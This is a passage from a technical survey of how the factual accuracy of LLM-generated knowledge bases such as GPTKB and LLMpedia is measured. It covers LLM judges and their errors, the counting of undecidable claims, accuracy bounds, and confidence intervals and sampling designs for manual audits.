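Figures for single topics are less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues report that 27.3% of the triples about politics were judged false, the highest share of the seven domains they list, and none were judged plausible. They suggest that GPT-4.1 mirrors the polarisation of political debate, but the verdicts came from Llama, not GPT-4.1. The split of 72.7% true and 27.3% false also matches 8 and 3 triples out of 11. If the sample was that small, the absence of plausible triples could easily be due to chance.

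The best evidence of how much the generating model matters is the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with two stronger models in the paper on the first GPTKB. The triples of all three went through the same check. The judge marked 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples as true, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. (GPT-4o-mini did better here than the 31% in the table because this comparison includes only its first five layers.)

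Under the same check, a stronger model doubled the share of true triples. The difference of 40 percentage points is nearly as large as the one between GPTKB and v1.5, which suggests that the change of model explains most of that rise. However, Llama 3.1 70B judged its own triples in this comparison. If it relied partly on memory, it may have accepted too many of them, although GPT-4o's triples still scored higher.

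### Taking away the description

The judge for GPTKB 2.0 could write its own search queries and saw a short description of each subject. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, a companion paper about the website, report that the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% without the description. They conclude that descriptions make triples much easier to understand. This makes sense for triples about people with common names, such as John Martin.

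GPT-5.1 wrote both the triples and the descriptions. One triple places Calusa Beach in Monroe County, Florida, and the description says that the beach is in a state park in the Florida Keys. A judge that treats this description as evidence already has most of the support for the triple before it searches. If GPT-5.1 had put the beach in the same wrong place both times, the description would have made a false triple look true. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the main paper on GPTKB 2.0.

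The comparison isn't quite like for like, either. The figures without descriptions match the average of three judges that the main paper tested separately:

| Judge, without descriptions | Searches | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed queries | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
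| Average | | 80.0% | 10.3% | 7.7% |

Some of the change could therefore come from using different judges. The share of false triples rose from 0.5% to 7.7% almost entirely because of Llama 4 Scout, which never used "plausible" and apparently treated a lack of evidence as a contradiction. Opus and Gemini also averaged 80% true, but they marked less than 2% as false. Without a description, they mainly left more facts undecided.

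People seem to need the descriptions too, so the drop without them is probably not specific to automatic judges. When the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions, they rated 83.5% as true, compared with 94.5% in a later sample of 200 with descriptions. It still isn't clear how much of the drop comes from ambiguous names and how much from evaluators trusting the description. One could test this by checking the triples that passed only with a description against sources that clearly concern the right subject.

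### Typical errors of judges

Adam and Kliegr found that almost all of their judge's false confirmations occurred because the text supported only part of the statement. GPTKB v1.5 contains triples that could lead to this error, such as (Connections (TV series), hasMethod, tt0078588). The object is the series' identifier in the film database IMDb, so the relation makes no sense. A search for the subject and object would probably find the IMDb page, and a judge that ignored the relation could confirm the triple because both appear there. Judges can also miss the direction of a relation. Adam and Kliegr cite a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT detected only 30% of the cases where researchers had swapped the two entities.

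Judges can also miss unsupported details. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the reverse task, in which judges compare sentences with the triples the sentences should express. Twelve of 220 texts added something the triples didn't contain, and the judges flagged only one. They were much better at spotting omissions. Eleven of the texts left out a triple, and one judge noticed ten of these and the other nine. On a larger set, the judges did catch some additions that exaggerated a relation, such as "plays for" where the triple only had "club".

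The most serious error for fact-checking is to find support in a text that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Adam and Kliegr tested language models on 1,000 sentence pairs from a standard benchmark for judging whether one text follows from another. In 310 pairs, the first sentence neither supported nor contradicted the second. Llama 3 8B wrongly found support in 248 of these, Llama 3 70B in 63 and Llama 3.1 405B in 38, or 12%. The larger models made this error less often, but the results are less reassuring than Hu and colleagues' description of the task as generally considered solved.

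Judges also reject facts that a text supports. In the biomedical test, Llama 3 70B sometimes treated a slightly reworded name as a different entity. In the sentence test, it judged "a girl is sitting" to contradict a sentence about a woman sitting in a chair. Llama 3 8B judged a description of a man waiting for the green light to contradict one of him waiting at a red light.

The judge can be right when it disagrees with the official answer. One sentence described a couple posing for a picture in which an "angry" man "chokes" a woman who is sticking out her tongue. The official answer was that this implies a man chokes a woman. Llama 3.1 405B disagreed because the quotation marks suggest that the man is only pretending, which seems the better reading.

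## How to count facts that no check can decide

Even a judge that reads every page correctly will leave some facts undecided, so anyone who reports an accuracy has to choose how to count them. With the same verdicts, that choice can change the reported accuracy by 30 percentage points.

### Why a fact stays undecided

An undecided fact may be:

- true but undocumented, such as a detail about a local politician that no accessible page mentions;
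- invented, such as a prize that the politician never won;
- too vague to test, such as the claim that Vannevar Bush was influential;
- dependent on missing context, such as the claim that someone "served in the war", which doesn't say which war;
- documented on a page that the search didn't return.

True facts with no documentation are probably rare, because a model usually learns a true fact from some text. But that text may no longer be online, or the model may have inferred the fact, as GPT-3 seems to have inferred people's native languages from their names.

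A search often misses documentation that exists. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had models built on Llama 3.1 8B write biographies, then checked each claim against ten web search results and, separately, against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. For the models that wrote at length, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia than with web search.

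Some researchers separate these cases before counting. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a language model screens out claims with vague terms or ambiguous references without looking at any evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), human annotators have one label for opinions and another for malformed claims, which leaves "not enough info" for claims that better evidence might settle.

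Other studies combine even more cases under one label. In *ElementCheck* (2026), "not enough evidence" also covers claims that the search results only partly verify and claims on which the results conflict. Vannevar Bush's date of death is well documented, but it would count as undecided there if the search found both dates. The share of undecided facts is therefore hard to compare across studies.

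### LLMpedia's articles and how its makers checked them

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write encyclopedias from memory. The procedure resembles GPTKB's and also starts with Vannevar Bush, but it produces articles instead of triples. The model proposes six or seven section headings to suit the subject, writes the article, and marks possible further subjects as links. It then rejects links that don't deserve an article, such as "engineer". GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. When the researchers compared 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three sets.

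Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the website, put the size of the public audit at 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged them against one of two tiers of evidence:

- for a subject that Wikipedia covers, the full Wikipedia article;
- for other subjects, up to three web pages, chosen with the help of quality scores for 133 sites such as Britannica and Reuters. The program blocks Wikipedia and Wikidata in this search.

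The program searches only for the subject's name. This prevents mistakes in an article from leading the search to pages that repeat them, but it also means the program never looks for the particular claim. If an article states that a scientist advised a company, and only the company's Wikipedia page mentions this, the claim stays undecided. The researchers also instructed the judge never to treat a claim as refuted just because a text doesn't mention it.

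GPT-5-mini's claims received these verdicts:

| Subjects | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three steps | Wikipedia | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six steps | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, covered by Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, not covered by Wikipedia | Web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

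### One set of verdicts, several accuracies

Let *S*, *C* and *U* be the numbers of supported, contradicted and undecided claims, and *N* their total. Two scores are in common use:

- *S* / *N*, the supported share of all claims, which is 68.4% for the subjects in the random sample that Wikipedia covers;
- *S* / (*S* + *C*), the supported share of the decided claims, which is 68.4 / 69.6, or about 98%.

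Researchers call both ratios precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the word for *S* / *N*. Saeed and Razniewski use it for *S* / (*S* + *C*) and call *S* / *N* the true rate. A reader who compares precision across such papers could find a 30-point gap between two equally accurate models.

The two scores can rank the same sets of claims differently. GPT-5-mini does much worse three steps from Vannevar Bush than one step away by *S* / *N* (80.3% against 94.0%), but slightly better by the researchers' precision (98.7% against 97.9%).

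The 98% for the random sample is approximate, because Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision for each article and then average over the articles, which gives 97.1%. Pooling the claims can give a different result. Suppose one article has nine supported claims and one undecided, and another has one supported, one contradicted and eight undecided. Pooling gives 10/11, or 91%, but the articles score 100% and 50%, which average to 75%.

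Averaging also requires a rule for texts that contain no claims. One model that Amatya and colleagues tested answered most questions with a word or so. On one set of instructions, its precision was 10% when answers without claims scored zero, and 78% when the researchers left those answers out.

A third option is to give undecidable claims partial credit. *FactBench* (2024, unrelated to the test set of that name that Shami and colleagues used) counts an undecidable claim as some fraction of an unsupported one in its hallucination score. *Nomad* (2026) gives 1 point to a supported claim and 0.25 to a claim whose cited source can't be retrieved. With those weights, the random sample would score 76%.

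All these scores involve a guess about how many undecided claims are true. If *t* is that share, and the supported and contradicted verdicts are right, then

accuracy = (*S* + *tU*) / *N*.

Setting *t* to 0 gives *S* / *N*, and setting it to 0.25 gives the score with partial credit. Leaving out the undecided claims is the same as setting *t* to *S* / (*S* + *C*), which assumes that they are true as often as the decided ones. For LLMpedia that would be 98%, which is hard to believe because the claims that can be decided from a Wikipedia article tend to be the main facts about a subject, and a model is more likely to know those than the details the article omits.

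Without any guess about *t*, the verdicts give only a lower and an upper bound:

*S* / *N* ≤ accuracy ≤ (*S* + *U*) / *N*.

Counting every undecided claim as false gives a lower bound on accuracy, and counting every one as true gives an upper bound. For the random sample, accuracy is therefore between 68.4% and about 99%. The gap between the bounds equals the share of undecided claims, so a check that decides few claims can't give a tight range, however reliable it is. For the first GPTKB, where the judge called 61% of the triples plausible, the range is 31% to 93%.

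The range for all of GPT-5-mini's articles is wider than for the random sample because Wikipedia covers only 56.7% of their subjects. For the others, the researchers used web pages, but they found no usable page for 28.2% of those subjects and left them out of the figures. An invented subject would probably be left out too. If every subject has the same number of claims and those with no evidence count as undecided, the lower bound for the whole encyclopedia is about 57% and the upper bound is still about 99%.

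Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below what leading models score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5-mini, because 68.4% is a lower bound that counts none of the undecided claims as true, whereas every MMLU question can be marked against an answer key. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these subjects is below 90% only if fewer than about 71% of the undecided claims are true. That may well be the case, but it can't be determined from the verdicts.

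Some checks don't allow an upper bound. VeriScore, the program Amatya and colleagues used, labelled claims only as supported or unsupported, so a true claim without evidence got the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of the program's "supported" labels were correct, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels were.

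### Is the main failing unverifiability or error?

In their companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini's main failing is "silence, not error", since 30.5% of its claims are undecided and only 1.2% are contradicted. They also describe the undecided claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". The second statement fits the evidence better, because a false claim counts as contradicted only if the judge finds a text that conflicts with it.

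Let *f* be the share of claims that are false and *r* the chance that a false claim meets such a text. If the judge never contradicts a true claim, the contradicted share is *f* × *r*. An observed 1.2% is then compatible with very different amounts of error:

| Chance that a false claim is contradicted (*r*) | Share of claims that are false (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% |
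| 4% | 30% |

A page is likely to contradict a wrong founding year, because most articles about an organisation give the right one. It is unlikely to contradict a made-up award, collaborator or minor post, such as Vannevar Bush's Fermi Award. Pages about obscure subjects tend to be short, so they can contradict fewer invented details.

Professional fact-checkers face the same difficulty. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how the websites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence against the claim itself in only 20 cases. One of the paper's examples is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody had written that vaccine production would spare the sharks until fact-checkers did.

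In 49 cases the fact-checkers instead traced the claim to its source, such as a satirical article or a misread law. That can't be done for a claim a model produced from memory. In another five cases they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it, which LLMpedia's judge isn't allowed to do. The 20 out of 75 isn't an estimate of *r* for LLMpedia, because the reasons people spread rumours differ from the reasons models get dates wrong. But the fact-checkers could search anywhere, while LLMpedia's judge had only one Wikipedia article or up to three web pages.

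The results by distance from Vannevar Bush have the same weakness. The contradicted share is at most 2% at every step, and Saeed and Razniewski infer from this that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods as it moves to more obscure subjects. That would follow if *r* stayed the same. But if *r* were 50% one step from Bush and 5% six steps away, the observed 2.0% and 1.0% would mean that 4% of the claims were false at one step and 20% at six.

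The contradicted share also depends on how the judge separates "contradicted" from "undecided". An earlier version of the paper reported 74.7% supported, 9.8% contradicted and 15.5% undecided for a random sample of GPT-5-mini's subjects that Wikipedia covers. The encyclopedia grew between the two versions, so the samples differ, but the articles on ancient Babylon show the same shift. For Llama's articles on that topic, the contradicted share fell from 15.5% to about 3% and the undecided share rose from 11.5% to about 28%, while the supported share fell only from 73% to 69%. The judge probably now labels as undecided many claims that it used to label contradicted.

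The newer labels may well be better, but the earlier verdicts would put the upper bound at about 90% instead of 99%. The bounds hold only if the judge's decisions are right, and a human audit checked them for only 129 claims.

The researchers' companion paper also provides some evidence in their favour. It shows the verdicts for GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided, and the web pages then supported five of those six. This is a single article, picked as a demonstration and about an organisation with a large online presence, but most of its undecided claims were true.

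Hand checks in other projects suggest a wide range for *t*. Parović and colleagues found that a third of Llama's book facts were true among those really missing from Wikidata. Veseli and colleagues found that 90% of GPT-3's highest-confidence statements were true. If *t* for LLMpedia's undecided claims were somewhere in that range, GPT-5-mini's accuracy would be between about 79% and 96%, and 4% to 21% of its claims would be false. This is a rough guess, because the hand checks covered other models and other kinds of fact. Even 4% is more than three times the 1.2% that the judge contradicted, so it seems premature to call error the minor problem.

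### Checks that would narrow the bounds

The easiest improvement is to search for each undecided claim instead of only for its subject, and to use the web pages even for subjects that Wikipedia covers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a supported or refuted verdict overrides another annotator's "not enough info" because it comes with evidence. The same rule could combine LLMpedia's two tiers. For the article on the annual meeting, it would narrow the bounds from 40–100% to 90–100%. Claims that one tier supports and the other contradicts would have to stay undecided until someone compared the sources.

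More searching mostly raises the lower bound. Lowering the upper bound requires sources complete enough that an omission contradicts the claim, such as a full list of an award's winners or a company's directors. A program could pick out the claims for which such a list exists and check those separately. No such list exists for a hobby or a friendship, so *r* will stay low whatever the program does.

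Vague claims need different treatment because no source can settle them as written. Sometimes the article supplies the missing context, such as which war the claim refers to, and a program can add that to the claim before searching. Otherwise it is reasonable to remove the claim from *N* and report how many were removed. In the hand check by Amatya and colleagues, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims, including bare song titles that VeriScore had extracted. If 8% of LLMpedia's claims were also untestable and all of them were among the undecided, removing them would raise the lower bound from 68.4% to about 74%.

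People can settle many of the remaining claims. The annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) look for outside evidence whenever the reference answer doesn't settle a claim, and they don't penalise a detail merely because the reference lacks it. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes a two-stage process in which annotators could label a passage "unverifiable" in the first stage, when they used Wikipedia as the reference, but not in the second.

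Removing the label guarantees a verdict for every passage, but it can also cause claims to be counted as errors only because evidence is lacking. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) warns that systems limited to "support" and "refute" risk misclassifying claims when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. It is safer to let people leave a claim undecided and accept a narrower range instead of a single figure. For example, if people could settle 80% of LLMpedia's undecided claims and found half of those true, the bounds for the random sample would be about 81% and 87%.

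## Estimating accuracy from a manually checked sample

People can estimate the accuracy of a large knowledge base, with a margin of error, by checking a random sample of it. For GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues checked 100 of the 100 million triples by hand. They judged 75 to be right and 14 to be wrong, and left the other 11 undecided.

### Why the size of the collection hardly matters

In simple random sampling, every fact has the same chance of being picked. If *x* of the *n* picked facts are true, the estimated accuracy is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary:

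standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Here *p* is the true accuracy, which is unknown, so people usually substitute the estimate. If 75 of 100 sampled facts are correct, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is about 8.5 points.

The size of the collection doesn't appear in this formula. If 75% of the facts are true, a randomly picked fact has a 75% chance of being true, whether the collection has ten thousand facts or 100 million. Size matters only when the sample is a substantial part of the collection, because only the unchecked facts are uncertain. Multiplying the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) corrects it for a collection of *N* facts. A margin of 5 points requires at most 278 facts from a collection of 1,000, 370 from 10,000 and 385 from 100 million. Klie,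 Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, cite the rule of thumb that the correction is negligible if the sample is less than a tenth of the collection.

Turning the formula round gives the sample size for a chosen margin *e*, which is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²:

| Margin of error | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 75% | Accuracy 90% |
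|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 73 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 289 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,801 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 7,203 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many facts, so few projects get it below 2 or 3 percentage points by hand. Someone with no estimate of the accuracy can use the 50% column, which assumes the worst case. The figures for small samples at high accuracy are rough, as explained below.

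An overall sample also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy for any one subject. If 10 of the 100 facts concern politics and 7 of those are true, the accuracy for politics could be anywhere between about 40% and 89%. A larger sample doesn't correct for biased selection. Ten thousand facts about Vannevar Bush and his colleagues would give a very precise estimate for the best-documented part of GPTKB, but not for GPTKB as a whole.

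Klie and colleagues write about labels that people attach to training data, where the statistical problem is the same. They say that most projects choose sample sizes without justification and report a single figure with no margin of error. For anyone who only needs to know whether the data are good enough, they recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. A checker inspects a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if it has at most a set number of errors. If 59 randomly picked facts are all true, for example, the checker can be 95% confident that accuracy is above 95%, since a collection at 95% or below would pass less than 5% of the time. But a collection that is 99% accurate would fail this test almost half the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors reduces both the risk of rejecting a good collection and the risk of accepting a bad one. Klie and colleagues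 found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, though it doesn't produce an estimate.

### From an estimate to an interval

The simplest interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well for accuracies near 50% but badly near 100%, where a good knowledge base should be. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) simulates an analyst who checks sports facts from NELL, a knowledge graph that a program built from web pages, until the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points. In 7% of 1,000 runs, the first 30 facts were all true, so the estimated accuracy was 100% and the standard error was zero. The analyst then stopped with an interval from 100% to 100%, although 9% of the facts in the collection were false.

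The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error from each possible accuracy instead of from the estimate. It contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed *p̂*. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 30 true facts out of 30, this gives 88.6% to 100%, which includes the true accuracy of 91%. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) proposed replacing the Wald interval used in earlier work on knowledge graphs. Klie and colleagues prefer an exact interval calculated from the probabilities of the possible counts, which is a little wider.

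Hoeffding's inequality gives an even more conservative interval. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) of the true accuracy. This holds for any sample size and any accuracy, without approximation, but the interval is wide because the inequality always allows for the worst case. A 5-point margin at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires checking 738 facts even if accuracy is 90%, compared with 139 in the table above.

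The three methods give these 95% intervals for the hand check of GPTKB v1.5 and for the 248 correct lines out of 250 that Garrido-Merchán and Puente found in their hand check of Claude Sonnet 3.7:

| Method | 75 of 100 | 248 of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 66.5% to 83.5% | 98.1% to 100.3% |
| Wilson | 65.7% to 82.5% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| Hoeffding | 61.4% to 88.6% | 90.6% to 100% |

The Wald interval for the second sample goes above 100%, which is impossible. Wilson's is the most useful of the three in both cases.

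All of these are confidence intervals. At the 95% level, 95% of repeated samples would give an interval that contains the true accuracy. This doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it, though most readers take it that way. Marchesin and Silvello regard this as a serious drawback, since researchers normally evaluate a knowledge base once. They recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which allow that reading if one accepts a prior, a starting assumption about the accuracy.

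The prior has the form Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of true and false facts seen beforehand. If *x* of *n* checked facts are true, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). The credible interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of the posterior. If all accuracies are equally likely initially (*a* = *b* = 1), the interval for 75 true facts out of 100 is almost the same as Wilson's.

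Marchesin and Silvello's program tries three neutral priors and uses whichever gives the shortest interval. With simple random sampling and a 5-point margin, it needed 96 checks on average for the NELL facts, compared with 114 for Wilson's interval, and 182 compared with 190 for a sample from DBpedia. But choosing the prior after seeing the data weakens the claim of 95% probability, which holds for a prior fixed in advance. If all 30 checked facts are true, the shortest interval comes from a prior that favours accuracies close to 0% and 100%, and it runs from about 95% to 100%. The program would therefore also stop at 30 facts, with an interval that excludes the true accuracy of 91%.

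A prior based on similar collections can reduce the number of checks much further. In one example, an analyst expects DBpedia's accuracy to resemble that of two graphs with accuracies of 80% and 90%, and needs only 63 checks instead of 222. But each of the two priors carries the same weight as 100 facts already checked. Using the accuracy of one language model's output as a prior for another's would assume much of what the sample is meant to measure.

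### Comparing the hand check with the machine check

The web judge's figure for GPTKB v1.5, 75.5% of 1,000 triples, almost exactly matches the hand check. However, the hand-checked sample of 100 is too small for this match to be good evidence that the judge is accurate.

The Wilson interval for the judge's figure is 72.7% to 78.1%. This is a range for the share of all 100 million triples that the judge would mark as true, not the share that are true. The hand check tests whether those two shares are close, but its interval is wider, at about 66% to 82%. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 9 points. The judge's figure could be about 8 points too low or 9 points too high, and a match this close could still easily occur. The difference in the share of triples marked false (14% by hand, 19.5% by machine) is also within the range of chance.

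The researchers would have had to check about 400 triples by hand to get the margin on the difference down to 5 points, and about 3,800 to get it down to 3. Giving the person and the judge the same triples is more efficient, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they disagree. Even if their totals match, the judge could still be wrong about individual facts, because the false triples it accepts could offset the true ones it rejects.

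### 250 lines from 25 topics

The intervals for 248 out of 250 assume that the facts were drawn independently, but Garrido-Merchán and Puente took ten lines from each of 25 topics. If a model knows one philosopher well but confuses another with a namesake, the ten lines about each will tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If a sample has *m* facts from each group, then

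design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two facts from the same group. It is 0 if the facts are unrelated and 1 if each group is either all true or all false. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent facts that would be equally informative.

With ten lines per topic and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 250 lines therefore give about as much information as 132 independent lines, and the lower end of the Wilson interval falls from 97.1% to 95.8%. With ρ = 1, they would give only as much as 25. Two errors are too few to estimate ρ, although it is probably small here. A lower bound that makes no assumption about ρ has to treat the 25 topics, not the lines, as the independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of only 72%, which is below the 80% the researchers set out to beat.

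They also argue that 250 lines are enough in theory, because their formula requires about 258. The formula actually gives about 2,580, so the 258 looks like an arithmetic error. The formula is very conservative, and a single accuracy figure doesn't require that many facts. A bigger limitation is that all 25 topics are famous, from Plato to the Cold War, and no confidence interval computed from them applies to obscure topics.

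### Checking several facts about one entity

Related facts carry less information, but they are quicker to check. Someone who has just worked out which John Martin a triple refers to can check two more facts about him quickly. Marchesin and Silvello model annotation time as 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact. One fact about a new entity therefore takes 70 seconds, while three facts about the same entity take 120 seconds, or 40 seconds each.

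Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, developed sampling methods to exploit this saving. The best known is two-stage weighted cluster sampling, in which a cluster is the set of all facts with the same subject:

1. Draw an entity at random, with a probability proportional to its number of facts.
2. Pick up to *m* of its facts at random and check them.
3. Repeat for more entities, and average the shares of true facts found for each.

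The upper limit *m* prevents the checkers from spending a whole day on an entity with hundreds of facts. Gao and colleagues recommend 3 to 5. This agrees with the textbook solution, which balances the time saved against the information lost:

*m* = √[(45/25) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

It gives 4 facts per entity for ρ = 0.1 and between 2 and 3 for ρ = 0.2. With 3 facts per entity, the method saves time as long as the design effect is below 70/40 = 1.75, which means ρ must be below about 0.38.

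Marchesin and Silvello compared both kinds of sampling in simulations. These are the average numbers of facts, and the estimated working time, for a 5-point margin with Wilson intervals:

| Collection | Accuracy | Simple random sampling | Two-stage cluster sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 114 facts, 2.1 hours | 129 facts, 1.6 hours |
| DBpedia | 85% | 190 facts, 3.6 hours | 234 facts, 2.7 hours |
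| FactBench | 54% | 378 facts, 6.3 hours | 257 facts, 3.1 hours |
| Artificial graph | 90% | 131 facts, 2.5 hours | 121 facts, 1.1 hours |

The artificial graph has 101 million facts and the NELL set has 1,860, yet at similar accuracy they need samples of similar size. On NELL and DBpedia, cluster sampling requires checking more facts but takes about a quarter less time. The larger savings in the last two rows are less typical. In the artificial graph, errors occur at random, so whether one fact is correct is unrelated to whether others about the same entity are. In FactBench, many false facts are altered versions of true ones, so an entity is likely to have both true and false facts, which probably makes ρ negative.

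Cluster sampling could easily save less time on a generated knowledge base, because all the facts about an invented entity are false together. In GPTKB v1.5, the judge labelled 11.3% of the entities unverifiable. If all of these were invented, with no true facts and as many facts as the other entities, ρ would be at least 0.39 and cluster sampling would save no time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because only nine of the 50 unverified triples that Ghosh and colleagues examined had a doubtful subject. This would imply a ρ of about 0.14 from invented entities, and checking three facts per entity would still save about a quarter of the time.

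### Sorting the facts before sampling

Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups (strata), takes a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum. Suppose that 60% of the facts are in a stratum with 95% accuracy and 40% are in one with 45% accuracy, so overall accuracy is 75%. Stratifying prevents the sample from including too many facts from the better stratum by chance, so 68 facts give the same margin of error as 100 drawn at random from the whole collection.

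Stratified sampling doesn't reduce the number of facts to check if the strata are equally accurate. In GPTKB v1.5, for example, the layers would probably make poor strata, because accuracy hardly changed with distance from Vannevar Bush. Stratifying by the number of facts per entity, which Gao and colleagues tried, is not much better. Ideal strata would separate the true facts from the false ones, but if we could already do that, we wouldn't need a sample.

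Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, let language models do the sorting. Four open models vote from memory on whether each fact is true. The program averages the votes for each entity, puts entities with similar averages into the same stratum, and draws facts from every stratum for people to check. For a 5-point margin, people had to check this many facts on average:

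| Collection | Cluster sampling | With strata from the models' votes | With ideal strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench (28% true) | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The models' votes were unreliable by themselves. DeepSeek-V3's votes implied that 47% of the DBpedia facts were accurate, when 85% were. But in this design, a wrong vote only puts an entity in an unsuitable stratum. This makes the sample less efficient without biasing the estimate, because people still decide which facts are true. The gain was small on DBpedia because the votes explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between entities, compared with 35% on NELL.

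Having four models vote on every fact would be expensive for a collection the size of GPTKB. For graphs with 20 million facts, the researchers asked the models about only 50,000, for $34, and trained small models to predict their votes on the rest. On a graph with 75% accuracy, this reduced the number of facts people had to check from 279 to 256. The reduction is modest for the added complexity, so a project that plans to check only 100 or 200 facts may do better with a simpler design.

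Over 1,000 runs, the estimates were also slightly too high on average, at 92% for NELL (true accuracy 91%) and 87% for DBpedia (true accuracy 85%). This is probably because checking stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and when the estimate is above 50%, a chance streak of true facts narrows the interval. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this bias.

An elaborate sampling design can also be wasteful. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) estimated how often a program had linked terms in medical abstracts to the right concept. They divided the links into five strata by subject and checked up to five links for each term. After checking 2,749 of the 11,184 links, they estimated the program's accuracy at 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. By the usual formula, about 135 independently drawn links would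 have given that margin. Clustering explains only part of the difference, because with at most five links per term the design effect is at most 5, which would raise the number needed to about 675. The researchers report that their design cut checking time by 29%, but they compared it with a simple random sample of the same size, not one with the same margin.

An older method, *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016), uses checked facts to infer whether unchecked ones are correct. For example, if a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, logical rules imply that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. In the paper's small example, three checks settle all eight facts. However, the method treats its rules as true, so an error in a rule or a human verdict spreads to other facts. It also picks the facts that settle the most others rather than a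 random sample, so the formulas for the margin of error don't apply. It stops when the estimate stops changing, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Marchesin and colleagues add that the method scales poorly to large graphs.

### The average fact and the average entity

"75% accurate" usually means that 75% of the facts are true. It can also mean that the percentage of true facts for each entity, averaged over all entities, is 75%. These two measures can differ widely. Suppose a knowledge base has 90 facts about Vannevar Bush, of which 81 are true, and 10 about an obscure colleague, of which 5 are true. Then 86% of the facts are true, but the average accuracy per entity is (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%.

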